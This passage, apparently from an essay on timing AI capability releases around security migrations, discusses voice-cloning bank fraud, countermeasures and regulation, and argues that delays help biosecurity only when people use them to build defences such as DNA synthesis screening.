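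OpenAI then tried something close to timing a capability's release around a migration. In March 2024 it announced a model that could copy a voice from 15 seconds of speech, declined to release it widely, and urged banks to phase out voice authentication. The delay probably achieved little, because other companies already sold voice-cloning tools, and Cox had used one a year earlier. Some banks also did not use the time to switch. In July 2025 Sam Altman told a Federal Reserve conference that AI had completely defeated voice checks and that some financial institutions still relied on them.

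In most of the documented thefts, a person trusted a voice and no automated check was involved. *The Three-Second Theft* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that in 2025 Sharon Brightwell, a retiree in Florida, gave a courier $15,000 in cash after a caller who sounded like her daughter claimed to have caused a car accident. *When your voice is no longer proof* (Seth, 2026) describes a 67-year-old man in Kolkata who sent 95,990 rupees to someone who sounded like an acquaintance. Victims rarely have a recording of the call, so it can be hard to establish whether the voice was a clone or a good imitation.

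In the largest recent case, fraudsters who used AI to impersonate someone took €95 million from the Italian bank Fideuram or its clients (McConvey, 2026, *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud*). The accounts conflict, since that headline refers to messages while CaraComp's *Deepfake Attack* (2026) describes a telephone call in a cloned voice. In either version, the fraudsters seem to have deceived people, so the case is weak evidence about automated voice checks.

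Banks can replace voice checks by asking customers to confirm a payment in an app, which relies on a secret key in the customer's phone, or by calling customers back on a number the bank already holds. CaraComp says that banks are adding such steps, along with delays and second approvers for large transfers, but it sells face-recognition software and does not indicate how many banks have done so. A bank that adds an app but still accepts voice checks from customers who say they have lost their phones remains open to a kind of downgrade attack.

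Governments have mostly acted on fraud in general. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most customers tricked into paying fraudsters, up to £85,000, which gives the banks a financial reason to improve their checks. India tightened its rules on labelling AI-generated content in 2026, but criminals are unlikely to label fake calls. Neither measure sets a date after which banks may no longer accept a voice as proof of identity. A deadline of that kind finally got website owners to stop using SHA-1.

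Progress is also hard to measure. The FBI first counted AI-enabled fraud separately in its April 2026 report, and Seth notes that India has no national figure for voice cloning. There seems to be no public count of banks that still accept a voice as proof of identity. Private warnings would do little good now, because anyone can buy the tools.

A large bank can at least change the procedure for millions of customers at once, but nobody can do that for families. The best advice for someone who gets an urgent call that seems to come from a relative is to hang up and call the relative's saved number. This is free and usually works, but each person has to remember to do it while frightened.

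### When there is nothing to migrate to

For some dangers, there is no safer system to migrate to. If someone used AI to help create a disease for which no vaccine exists, people could not replace their immune systems. Screening DNA orders makes creating such a disease harder, but Gronvall points out that researchers can alter DNA without ordering it from a supplier, so even universal screening would not cover every method.

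"Wait until the transition is over" has no meaning when no transition has begun. In the exposure model, the vulnerable share stays at 100 per cent, so no future date is safer than today. A developer who promises to wait is therefore promising either a permanent ban or a delay of unknown length. A permanent ban may be justified, but its supporters have to defend it as one. They can't rely on the argument for timing capabilities around migrations, because that argument assumes there is a migration to wait for.

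Delay can still be very valuable if people use it to create a replacement. In the earlier example of eight years' work on a replacement and a ten-year roll-out, an attack on the day the work starts causes an exposure of 13v, and one a year later causes 12v. Each year of delay during the research therefore saves a full v, twice the yearly saving from a short delay halfway through the roll-out. If nobody has started the research, the same delay saves nothing, because the 13v just comes later. The saving is smaller if an attack would have made the researchers work faster.

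It makes sense to find out who would use a delay before asking for one. IFP, an American think tank, wants to delay dangerous actors' access to the riskiest biological capabilities while others build defences, and considers DNA synthesis the most promising place to intervene. By its count, fewer than 50 people worldwide work full-time on securing DNA synthesis. Another 50 people might help more than an extra year of delay.

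People can also reduce v, the loss that attackers cause while everyone is vulnerable. Gronvall wants more money for vaccine research and hospital preparedness, and *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) has chapters on detecting outbreaks, responding to them and recovering. Halving v halves the exposure no matter when the attack arrives, so nobody has to predict the date. Much of this work would also help in a natural pandemic. India's system for stopping suspicious transfers reduces losses from fraud in a similar way. It works regardless of how fraudsters persuaded their victims, and by June 2026 it had saved victims more than 111 billion rupees.

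The model has limits when the harm spreads by itself, because it treats v as fixed while an epidemic grows. A vaccine that arrives after a year cannot help those who have already died, but it can protect people who have not yet received it. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, an outbreak begins to shrink when more than two-thirds of people are immune, so the last third gain protection before they are vaccinated.

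The history of ciphers suggests also using the time to demonstrate threats safely. Organisations often needed a scare before they finished migrating, but waiting for a real attack would be terrible when it could start a pandemic. The ricin study gave the screening companies a comparable scare using only computer files, and they responded within two weeks. Diggans would like someone to repeat the study every six months, because the design tools it used were already two years old when *Science* published the results.
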